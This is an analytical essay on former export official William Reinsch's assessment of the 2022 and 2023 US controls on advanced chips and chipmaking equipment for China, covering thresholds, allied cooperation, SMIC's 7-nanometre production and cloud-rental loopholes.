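# William Reinsch on the October 2022 and October 2023 US Chip Export Controls

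## Reinsch's background and the policy he helped run

William Alan Reinsch (born 1946) is an American trade policy specialist who ran the US government's controls on dual-use exports, goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, from 1994 to 2001. He later joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, where he held a chair in international business and where his weekly column has occasionally covered export controls. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those rules broke with a policy Reinsch had helped run. His view of them starts from what he thought the older policy had achieved and why he had begun to doubt it.

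Reinsch learned about export controls in Congress. He worked on Capitol Hill from 1973 to 1993, mostly for Senator John Heinz and then Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, according to the announcement of his retirement as president of the National Foreign Trade Council (2015). For Heinz he worked on five revisions of the Export Administration Act, the law behind the controls at the time. The Senate confirmed him as under secretary of commerce for export administration in May 1994, and he served until March 2001. He testified before Congress 54 times in that job, by his own count in a 2021 CSIS column, *Export Control Policy Rears Its Ugly Head Once Again*. The technologies varied, but the accusation was always that the administration was letting something critical escape.

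He was then president of the National Foreign Trade Council, which lobbies for open trade on behalf of a few hundred American companies, from April 2001 to May 2016, according to the Stimson Center. Over the same years he sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. When CSIS announced his appointment around the start of 2018, he was also a senior adviser at the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren, which his CSIS profile now lists as a past role. He retired from CSIS on March 29, 2026, but was still publishing his column in late November.

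Reinsch's career gives him a stake in this debate, or at least a habitual way of seeing it. He spent 15 years speaking for companies that lose money when Washington tightens controls, and he helped run the older policy. But he doesn't simply take the industry's side. In October 2022 he wrote that business could no longer claim the old policy was viable.

### How an export control works

American companies can ship most goods abroad without asking the government. The exceptions are on a control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS is Reinsch's old bureau, which took its current name in 2002. In 2003 the list had detailed specifications for about 2,400 dual-use items (Congressional Research Service, 2003). A company may need a licence to export one of these. When BIS announces a "presumption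 of denial", applicants should expect a refusal.

Whether an export is controlled depends only partly on the item. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, distinguish list-based controls on items from controls on the end user (who is buying) and the end use (what for). The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names companies and other organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. In *Export Control: Too Much or Too Little?*, his column on the October 2022 rules, Reinsch pointed out the list's obvious weakness, which is that a newly listed company promptly sets up a shell company whose name isn't on it.

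American controls also apply to foreign-made goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory in Taiwan that makes chips with American equipment and software may need an American licence to sell them to certain Chinese customers. The Trump administration aimed this rule at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In another 2021 column, *Properly Protecting U.S. Security*, Reinsch argued against making it standard policy. He expected foreign firms to move research offshore to escape US law, and he thought a wider rule would target Japan and South Korea, whose cooperation Washington needed.

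The usual measure of how advanced a chip is is its process node, a label in nanometres for a generation of manufacturing; smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Chipmaking equipment means the machines that manufacture and test chips. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, the most demanding kind, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The US has long treated such equipment as dual-use and required licences to send it to China, as the congressional audit agency GAO noted in *Export Controls* (2008).

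### One or two generations behind

Reinsch dates the old policy to the Clinton years. In 2021 he described its general aim as keeping adversaries a generation or two behind the United States. Officials decided licences based on the particular buyer rather than banning whole classes of goods, and kept pressing other governments to do the same.

Reinsch explains the economic reasoning most fully in his October 2022 column. The government withholds the newest products but lets companies sell China older ones. The companies invest the profits in the next generation, which keeps them ahead. Chinese buyers can get decent American products, so they have less reason to pay for the development of Chinese ones. For this to keep working, the limit has to be a moving threshold that rises as technology advances, so that companies can export products that were once the most advanced. With a fixed limit,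 the controls would cover more and more ordinary products, and companies would lose the revenue.

The limits on computer exports, the contested technology of Reinsch's years in office, show how the threshold moved. Officials measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. In January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* raised the limit for China's group of countries to 85,000, in the sixth revision of the computer rules under Clinton. This twelvefold rise in five years roughly matched the growth in chip performance, which would be about tenfold by the rule of thumb Reinsch liked to quote, that performance doubled every 18 months. After he left, the Bush administration announced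 a further increase to 190,000 in January 2002, on grounds that GAO judged inadequate in its report on computer controls.

Reinsch defended all this in Reinsch (1998), *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, which he gave to a Senate subcommittee. Much of it concerned what inspectors could realistically police. Manufacturers had already sold thousands of machines in the range of 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and there was a second-hand market. A buyer could also buy several small computers that needed no licence and upgrade them with new boards to 5,000 or 6,000 MTOPS. Reinsch saw no sense in trying to "control the uncontrollable" at the expense of an industry that earned about half its revenue abroad and supplied the Pentagon.

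He also argued that fast computers mattered less than people thought. American engineers had designed the tanks, aircraft and missiles then in service on machines below 1,000 MTOPS, so computers were "not a choke point for military production". This argument doesn't apply as well to the chips of 2022, because computing power is a major input to advanced AI systems.

In October 2022 Reinsch called the policy effective, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives some reason to doubt that, at least for chip manufacturing. China was between seven and ten years behind the United States in 1986 and two years or less behind in 2002, helped by manufacturing technology it had acquired abroad. Officials told GAO that their practice was to keep China two generations behind, though the regulations contained no such standard. A new chip generation arrived every two or three years, so by 2002 China was at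 most one generation behind, which missed the officials' target and only just fit Reinsch's looser "one or two".

Alan Estevez, who held Reinsch's old job under President Biden, also disputes the link between Chinese sales and American research. He says companies can find the money elsewhere: "It's a big world out there" (quoted by the law firm Covington, 2026). That depends on whether sales in other countries would replace the lost Chinese ones. If companies would have made those sales anyway, the sales don't make up for the loss, and Reinsch's concern remains valid.

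### Running faster, and two ways to go wrong

Reinsch likes to compare the contest to a marathon, in which a competitor can win only by running faster or by tripping the other runner. Running faster stands for staying ahead through one's own innovation, and tripping the other runner stands for export controls. He used the comparison again in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), a column about the administration's controls on the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that in June of that year BIS had sent the company a letter restricting foreign access.

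Reinsch isn't the only one to use the image of a runner who can either run faster or trip his rival. The engineering professor Rakesh Kumar closed a Fortune article with it just before the 2022 rules came out, concluding that running faster is the better strategy (Kumar, 2022). Reinsch thinks the two strategies interact. He accepted in 2022 that holding a rival back widens the lead while one's own side tries to run faster. But in *Designing Out U.S. Technology* he ties the country's ability to run faster to the economic health of its companies, which do most of the innovating, so a control that costs them enough revenue slows the United States too.

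Reinsch sees two opposite errors in export controls. Under-controlling lets an adversary acquire technology that adds to its military strength. Over-controlling, in his view, harms one's own industry in two ways. Companies lose sales that would have paid for their next products, which he calls "kneecapping". Foreign buyers also turn to other suppliers, or their governments build up new ones, whose products may start out inferior but still be good enough. He says this has happened before with night vision equipment, communications satellites, high-performance computers and encryption.

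Reinsch calls China the American chip industry's best customer and its biggest threat. In the 2026 column, he faults both usual camps for seeing only half of this. He says hawks who want to keep American technology at home ignore the damage to the firms that produce it, while opponents who want to sell it everywhere to make it the world standard ignore the near certainty that some of it will reach the Chinese and Russian militaries.

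Reinsch's scheme describes two ways of missing the line but doesn't help an official find it, which he more or less admits when he writes that there is "no clear better choice". An exporter can call almost any rule over-controlling while a hawk calls the same rule too weak. Only his judgements on particular measures show what he would do.

### The columns of summer 2022

He had already had doubts for a while by then. In 2021 he thought it fair to ask whether the old approach had "run out of gas", given an adversary with the will and the money to become independent. His question concerned the weakest step in the policy, the assumption that selling China older products reduces its incentive to build its own. That is true only if the incentive depends on what Americans will sell. If Beijing has decided on independence regardless, the sales still bring in revenue but no longer slow China's efforts.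 Even so, Reinsch rejected the remedy then popular in Congress, which was to put older chips back under control.

In late July 2022, in the first part of *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, Reinsch noted hints that the administration wanted to degrade China's capabilities and not just keep it behind. The best evidence was a report that American officials were pressing ASML, which already couldn't sell its newest machines to Chinese chipmakers, to stop selling them some of its older ones. A week later, in the second part, he also cited equipment makers who said that Washington now required licences for equipment that could make chips at 14 nanometres or better, instead of 10. Officials might call this freezing China's progress while America ran faster, but Reinsch suspected that freezing and degrading were much the same. The administration confirmed the change of policy in October.

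Reinsch did approve of the focus on tools. He invoked the proverb about giving someone a fish or teaching them to fish, since a chip is one product, while a machine and the knowledge of how to use it let the owner keep making chips. American officials had reached the same view during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the Bucy Report of 1976, which urged the government to guard design and manufacturing know-how more than finished products. The study also found that because know-how serves both civilian and military production, officials who concentrated on it found it hard to stop, and the controls spread. That ought to bother Reinsch, who favors controls on tools but dislikes broad controls.

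Reinsch wasn't convinced, however, that denying China older machines it already had was the right policy, particularly during a chip shortage. He cited a report that China was already making 7-nanometre chips, two steps beyond the new 14-nanometre threshold, and wondered whether the policy "may have failed before it even began". That seems premature, because a factory that can make some advanced chips on imported machines still needs more machines to produce them in quantity. Estevez maintains that the later equipment controls have hurt China's ability to scale up, though he ran BIS when it imposed them and so is hardly a neutral judge.

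Most of the second column is about allies. The United States isn't the only producer of advanced chipmaking equipment, and Reinsch borrowed a comparison from Eric Hirschhorn, another former head of the bureau, who likened controls by one country alone to damming half the river. During the Cold War, the United States coordinated its controls with most of its NATO allies and Japan through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which ran from 1949 to 1994. Members reviewed proposed sales to the Soviet bloc and could block one another's exports, but some technology still got through. In 1987 American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators traced the technology to milling machinery from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway.

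Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. Its 42 members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's exports. Reinsch thought Russia's membership probably ruled out any new controls. Members meet once a year to make decisions and can take years to change their national rules afterwards. The arrangement had never done much about Chinese chipmaking. In 2002 GAO reported that the United States was the only member to see China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a problem.

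Estevez wanted the few countries that produce the most advanced technology to form a "fifth regime" alongside Wassenaar and the three existing groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. Reinsch called this a good idea and credited it to Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary at BIS. With so few producers, a small group could be effective. But he doubted that governments would act against China as quickly as they had against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and nobody had settled whether members would only share information or could veto each other's sales.

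His main worry came from COCOM's history. Some members had been keen to control a technology only once they dominated the market for it, when controls would shut out competitors. Those controls applied to the Soviet Union, a small market, whereas China is a far larger one and can retaliate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also finds that allies have more to lose this time. It adds that Chinese firms are good at absorbing the technology they obtain, while the Soviet economy was bad at it, a difference Reinsch's column leaves out.

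Reinsch told Estevez to expect "a long slog". Washington ended up issuing its own rules and pursuing deals with one or a few countries at a time. When it announced the October 2022 controls, it was still seeking agreement from Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and Reinsch was surprised that it hadn't secured this first.

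## The October 2022 rules: a fixed limit on China's chip technology

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted three things that China's chip industry had been getting from the United States: the most powerful AI chips, the equipment for making advanced chips, and the help of American engineers and companies. The main rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), says China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. BIS called the need urgent and issued the rule without first taking public comment, so the equipment controls took effect the same day.

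A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds. Gregory Allen, who directed CSIS's work on AI governance, gives them in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) as 300 trillion operations per second and, for the chip's connection to other chips, 600 gigabytes per second. The connection speed mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips wired together. Chips for games consoles, which work alone, could still be sold without a licence. Applications to sell the restricted chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to these chips, so that a foreign rival using American technology couldn't take over the sales.

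For equipment, the limit depended on what the Chinese factory made. The thresholds, from the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), were:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more

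Suppliers needed a licence to provide anything under American jurisdiction that they knew would help make chips at such a factory. BIS would deny licences by default for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

The rules also restricted the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. Chipmaking machines need constant attention, as Allen points out, and the supplier's engineers often have to be on site to advise and make repairs. Under the older rules, Americans needed permission to support foreign weapons programs, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. BIS argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries had made this hard to know. It now required Americans to get a licence to supply or service equipment at a factory above the thresholds, even if the equipment was outside US jurisdiction. An American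 who repaired a Japanese machine there could need a licence.

BIS expected the chip limits to lead to 1,600 more licence applications a year, compared with 50 for the newly listed equipment and five for the restriction on people. These counts are a poor guide to the economic effect, since Reinsch expected the equipment makers to lose the most sales.

### From staying ahead to holding China back

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had announced the thinking behind the rules three weeks earlier, in a speech on September 16. He said the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage over its competitors, which officials called the "sliding scale" approach, and "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS tied the new rules to this aim at a briefing on October 13, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

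In *Export Control: Too Much or Too Little?*, Reinsch took Sullivan to mean that Washington would now try to degrade China's military capabilities, which in practice meant reimposing controls on some items it had released. In the rule, officials described only limiting what China could obtain, so "degrade" is an interpretation. Others at CSIS shared it, including Matthew Reynolds, who in *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2022) thought the controls were meant to reduce the chipmaking ability China already had.

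Allen gives the most concrete evidence for this. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips that year. The rules cut off the plant that made them even from older equipment that less advanced Chinese factories could still buy. Allen concluded that Washington was trying to put the production line out of business. He thought it was trying to do the same to the most advanced plants of YMTC, a memory maker that Apple had been considering as a supplier for iPhones sold in China.

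Reinsch also thought that if any Chinese company may have to help the military, no civilian buyer is reliable, and it makes little sense to decide licences by who the buyer is, as his old bureau had done. He expected a return to the blanket controls of the Cold War. Allen's example supports him. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best server chips to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university got them through shell companies and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers. Banning sales to the whole country makes such evasion harder, though shell companies can operate outside China too.

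Reinsch admitted to "mixed feelings" about the rules in *Export Controls: The Dust Begins to Settle*, written nearly two months after the announcement. The rules ended a 30-year policy, but he thought they only reinforced, rather than caused, China's decision to become independent. He reported that most close observers found the rules "relatively airtight" because they covered the chips, the equipment and the people together. He had been warier in October, when he wrote that there is always leakage.

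Allen explains that the combination matters because a Chinese chip designer could win Nvidia's customers and still struggle to get its chips made. In early September the public had learned only that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that this would hand the market to Chinese designers, who could use the income to catch up. Allen thought their reasoning was sound but covered only part of the controls. The October rules also stopped foreign factories from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers, Chinese factories from buying the equipment to make them, and Chinese equipment makers from buying American components. Allen's argument is a good reply to Reinsch's worry that controls speed up Chinese development, as long as Chinese factories can't make these chips with the equipment they have.

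### Why a fixed threshold covers more every year

Reinsch said, without giving a source, that the rules covered less than 1 percent of chips sold. He expected their impact to become much greater within a few years because the threshold was fixed. In a June 2023 article for East Asia Forum, he and his CSIS colleague Emily Benson wrote that the administration did not intend to move the threshold, and that enforcement would become harder as the number of controlled products grew. Allen also expected the administration to hold the limits on AI chips constant, but he approved, since he saw the widening gap as the purpose of the policy.

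The generations of logic chips, known as process nodes, run roughly 14, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nanometres, followed by the generation that includes Intel's 18A process, which Intel was using for its newest processors in 2026. The table compares the fixed threshold with a moving one that keeps China two generations behind, as officials had told GAO they aimed to do.

| Year | Most advanced process in volume production | Two generations behind | The 2022 threshold |
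|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 nm | 14 nm | – |
| 2023 | 3 nm | 7 nm | 16/14 nm |
| 2026 | Intel 18A | 5 nm | 16/14 nm |

BIS set its limit in 2022 about where a moving threshold would have stood in 2019. Intel had been mass-producing 14-nanometre chips since 2014, so the technology was eight years old when the rules came out and is twelve years old now. Under the old practice, China might have been allowed by 2023 to buy what it needed to make 7-nanometre chips, the generation that became the centre of the controversy.

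The limit on AI chips works in a similar way. If performance doubles every 18 months, as Reinsch's rule of thumb has it, a line of chips with a tenth of the restricted performance reaches the limit in five years. But the rule covers only chips that also have the fast connection, which designers can leave out. Most chips will never come near either number, because washing machines don't need advanced chips and carmakers are reluctant to replace older designs that have already passed lengthy tests. Reinsch is right that the controls cover more products over time, but these are mostly at the top of the market, so the 1 percent would grow without ever approaching the whole industry.

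### A gamble on four questions

Reinsch called the rules "a gamble". He thought they would achieve their objective in the short run but could leave the United States weaker in the long run, depending on four questions:

1. How would the rules affect American companies' revenue and their investment in new products?
2. Would China develop its own technology faster?
3. Would other countries design out American technology to keep their products clear of future controls?
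4. Would other countries try to build competing industries of their own?

He answered the first two immediately, saying that companies would lose revenue and that China would "certainly" hurry. He was less sure about the others. Other countries now had a reason to avoid American technology, but the cost and difficulty of entering the chip industry made new competitors unlikely for now. His article with Benson shortened the list to three and left new competitors as a long-term risk.

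All four questions are about the policy's drawbacks. They don't cover whether China would actually go without advanced chips, which Reinsch more or less took for granted in the short run. The second question is also hard to test because, by his account, China was already set on independence, so any progress it makes might have happened anyway. Reynolds describes a more specific way the controls could affect that progress. Chinese chipmakers had long preferred the best foreign equipment to Chinese equipment, despite Beijing's efforts to promote its own suppliers. Once chipmakers could no longer rely on buying foreign equipment, their money would go to Chinese suppliers, who could spend it on better machines.

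### What the allies did

Reinsch thought the policy's success depended heavily on Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If they didn't adopt similar controls, China could buy from them, and their companies would take market share from American ones. BIS said it had consulted its allies before the announcement, but nearly two months later it still had no agreements, and Reinsch concluded that Washington was having trouble getting them. He predicted that the allies would probably cooperate tacitly and keep their options open, without the public agreement the administration wanted.

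That was wrong about Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries that mattered most for equipment. Both committed in 2023 to strong controls of their own, as Reinsch reported that September. Japan had joined in applying additional controls by June. The Biden administration had negotiated terms with both governments to align their equipment controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

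His prediction was more accurate elsewhere. Taiwan's government said the day after the announcement that its companies would comply with the law, which is close to the quiet cooperation he predicted. In mid-2023, South Korea and Taiwan were still under pressure to adopt their own controls. Allen thought the case-by-case treatment of foreign-owned factories would help win over South Korea, whose companies had invested heavily in Chinese plants. In 2024, BIS extended its memory controls to South Korean companies operating in China by widening the foreign direct product rule, so American law applied to them without a matching Korean rule.

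Reinsch was also right that the allies would look after their commercial interests. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service still found differences between the countries' controls and licensing. But he underestimated how much the allies would agree to, perhaps because he expected so little given COCOM's history.

### The chip in Huawei's phone

In late summer 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor, the Kirin 9000s. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart with Bloomberg News and found that SMIC had made the chip. Republicans in Congress saw this as a failure of enforcement. Reinsch and Matthew Schleich, a research intern at CSIS, were less alarmed. In *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* (2023), they doubted that SMIC could make such chips profitably at scale.

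Their reasoning is based on how SMIC made the chip. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print very fine lines. Only ASML makes them, and it has never had a licence to send one to China. SMIC had the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and are normally used for chips of 28 to 14 nanometres. To print finer lines, SMIC used multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another in the same place, with the lines of each falling between the lines of the last.

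This takes more machine time, since a chip may need three or four passes instead of one. It also produces more faulty chips, because every pass has to line up almost perfectly with the others. Schleich and Reinsch wrote that the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, could be as low as 15 percent. At that rate a factory makes almost seven chips for each one it can sell. They gave no source for the figure and presented it as a lower bound, so it is not a measurement of SMIC's actual yield.

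They concluded that 7-nanometre production would probably be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term, and that the lack of EUV machines put "a hard stop" on anything smaller. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there was no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale.

The phone was weaker evidence against the October 2022 rules than it seemed, because SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin-mining machines in July 2022, three months before the rules. It is also harder to credit the rules with SMIC's difficulties, because the Trump administration had persuaded the Dutch to block EUV exports years earlier. Reynolds thought this had already set an effective limit on Chinese manufacturing.

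### SMIC three years later

SMIC has continued to develop its 7-nanometre process and now uses a third version, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that SMIC had reached the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. Notebookcheck reports their estimate as about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 108 million for N6. SMIC's narrowest wiring is tighter than that in Intel's newest processors, though SemiAnalysis itself calls this comparison cherry-picked.

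SMIC did this without EUV by using up to four patterning steps on the tightest layers and compacting the transistor layout. This makes production more complex and expensive and raises the risk of faulty chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reports that SMIC relied on equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. Allen had noted this risk when the rules came out, writing that China had been buying far more equipment than it needed and that nobody yet knew how useful the stockpile would be.

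The "hard stop" has mostly held, however. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, TechInsights found that SMIC's N+3 process was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports another teardown of the Kirin 9030, which also showed a large gap in efficiency. In 2023 SMIC was two generations behind the most advanced producers, which were making 3-nanometre chips. By 2026 those producers had moved on another generation, while SMIC was still refining 7 nanometres. The controls look fairly successful if the aim was a large lead, but they failed if it was to degrade Chinese chipmaking, because SMIC makes better chips than it did in 2022.

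The forecast about profit is harder to judge. SMIC's quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made a net profit of $479.2 million and ran its factories at 93.7 percent of capacity, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue rose to $3.19 billion and profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. These results cover the whole company, which also sells many older kinds of chips, so SMIC could still be losing money on 7-nanometre chips.

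But Schleich and Reinsch were probably wrong to expect high costs to make production unsustainable. A chipmaker with poor yields loses customers when they can buy the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. The controls took much of that choice away from Chinese buyers of AI chips, which leaves SMIC with what James calls a captive market. Fifteen Chinese AI chipmakers are now competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

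The sceptics have a better case on scale, particularly for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 works for phones but expects low yields on data-centre chips, which are much larger. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer, and a chip works only if none lands on it. If half of phone-sized chips work, only a quarter of chips twice that size will, and under 2 percent of chips six times that size. Manufacturers can rescue some defective chips by switching off the faulty parts, but large chips are still harder to make.

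Huawei is still developing new AI processors despite the limit. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times, reports that Huawei said in September 2026 that its next Ascend processor, the 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of its original target. It also reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM. CXMT had reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall below the 2022 limit, and as of September 2025 BIS had not put it on the Entity List, so it could still buy American equipment.

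Chinese AI models are a poor measure of what Chinese factories can do, because the models' developers haven't had to rely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, for instance, used Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed to fall just below the 2022 limit.

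## The October 2023 update: chips designed to fall below the limit

Nvidia could sell the H800 in China because the October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it had both high computing power and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia's A100 had both. For China, Nvidia cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing power and sold the result as the A800. It then did the same with the newer H100, which became the H800.

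BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023. Reinsch, Schleich and Thibault Denamiel, a research associate at CSIS, explained the changes that week in *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023). They noted that the A800 had been a top seller in China and could still handle complex AI work. BIS had similarly found that some chips below its limit were nearly as good for training AI models as those above it.

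The update also added chipmaking equipment to the controls and put 13 Chinese companies on the Entity List, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Emily Benson, who had written about the earlier rules with Reinsch, wrote in *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) that the new equipment controls were meant to match those of Japan and the Netherlands. However, the American limits on some DUV lithography machines were stricter than the Dutch ones.

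### How the 2023 test works

BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and now measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication corrects for that. According to Nvidia's data sheets, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations or 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992 either way. The new limit of 4,800 is equivalent to the 2022 limit of 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The A800 had always exceeded that limit and had been legal only because its connection was slower.

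If the rule limited only TPP, a buyer could get round it by ordering more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If a designer cut the A100 into thirds, each piece would have a TPP of only 1,664 but keep the A100's density of about 6.0. The pieces would still need a licence, because BIS restricts chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 5.92. Quarters would fall below the TPP threshold, at 1,248 each, but the buyer would have four times as many chips to wire together.

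For chips designed or marketed for data centres, BIS set two tiers:

- **Licence:** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For China, BIS presumes it will refuse.
- **Notification:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS has 25 days to object.

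The table applies both tests to Nvidia's chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Connection (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | free | licence |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | free | licence |
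| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | free | free |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | licence | licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the update. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2, so Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. But Nvidia could restore the fast connection between chips, because the update no longer counted connection speed, and it gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained AI model, and the 2023 test doesn't measure it.

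The CSIS paper has a few mistakes about these rules. It prints one density limit as 2.92 instead of 5.92, which would let a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 3.0 escape both tiers. More importantly, it wrongly states that chips meant for non-military uses would mostly need no licence. BIS's exemption depends on the product, not the user. It covers chips below 4,800 TPP that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, so it wouldn't cover a powerful data-centre chip even if the buyer were a Chinese hospital. This fits Reinsch's 2022 conclusion that Washington no longer considered any civilian buyer in China reliable.

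The exemption also partly addresses his objection to fixed thresholds. BIS added it so that the limits wouldn't cover more and more consumer chips as these improved. But it stops at 4,800 TPP, and exporters must notify BIS before shipping gaming chips above that level to China.

BIS was also looking for ways to allow more exports of data-centre chips. It asked companies for hardware that would let a group of chips, perhaps 256 of them, work together at full speed but exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. Customers could then train small and medium AI models but not the largest. BIS was offering to exempt such products, but Reinsch and his co-authors mistook the request for a search for further controls. The idea might have appealed to Reinsch, who was very worried about over-controlling.

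### Chips that reach China through other countries

Chinese companies had also obtained restricted chips through intermediaries and smugglers. The CSIS paper cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the claim that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was among the buyers. The paper also says that about 40,000 to 50,000 of "these chips" were already in China. That figure is poor evidence of how much smuggling there was, because it could include A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before the autumn of 2022.

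BIS responded by requiring licences for sales to more than 40 additional countries, which it had flagged over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. It presumes it will approve sales to most of them, unless the buyer is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

Under the update, contract chipmakers should suspect that they need a licence if a company based in China orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. BIS chose criteria that chipmakers can check themselves, since a customer may not be honest about what a chip is for.

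### Renting chips abroad

Reinsch and his co-authors considered cloud computing the main gap left in the controls. A Chinese company could rent time on a chip in another country instead of importing one, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had rented access to A100s. BIS shared the concern but only asked for public comment on it. The three authors inferred that another rule was coming.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that this left companies unsure which parts still applied, since some parts only repeated earlier guidance.

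The uncertainty extended even to the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply such chips to these subsidiaries. The guidance did not cover chips that the subsidiaries rented rather than bought.

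BIS finally restricted chip rental in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. A rented chip doesn't cross a border, so BIS controls the supply of chips to the data centre. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports.

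"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s, counted across any data centres linked to work as one. Data centres that already supply more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls. Reinsch and his co-authors had pointed out this gap in 2023.

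### The burden on companies and on BIS

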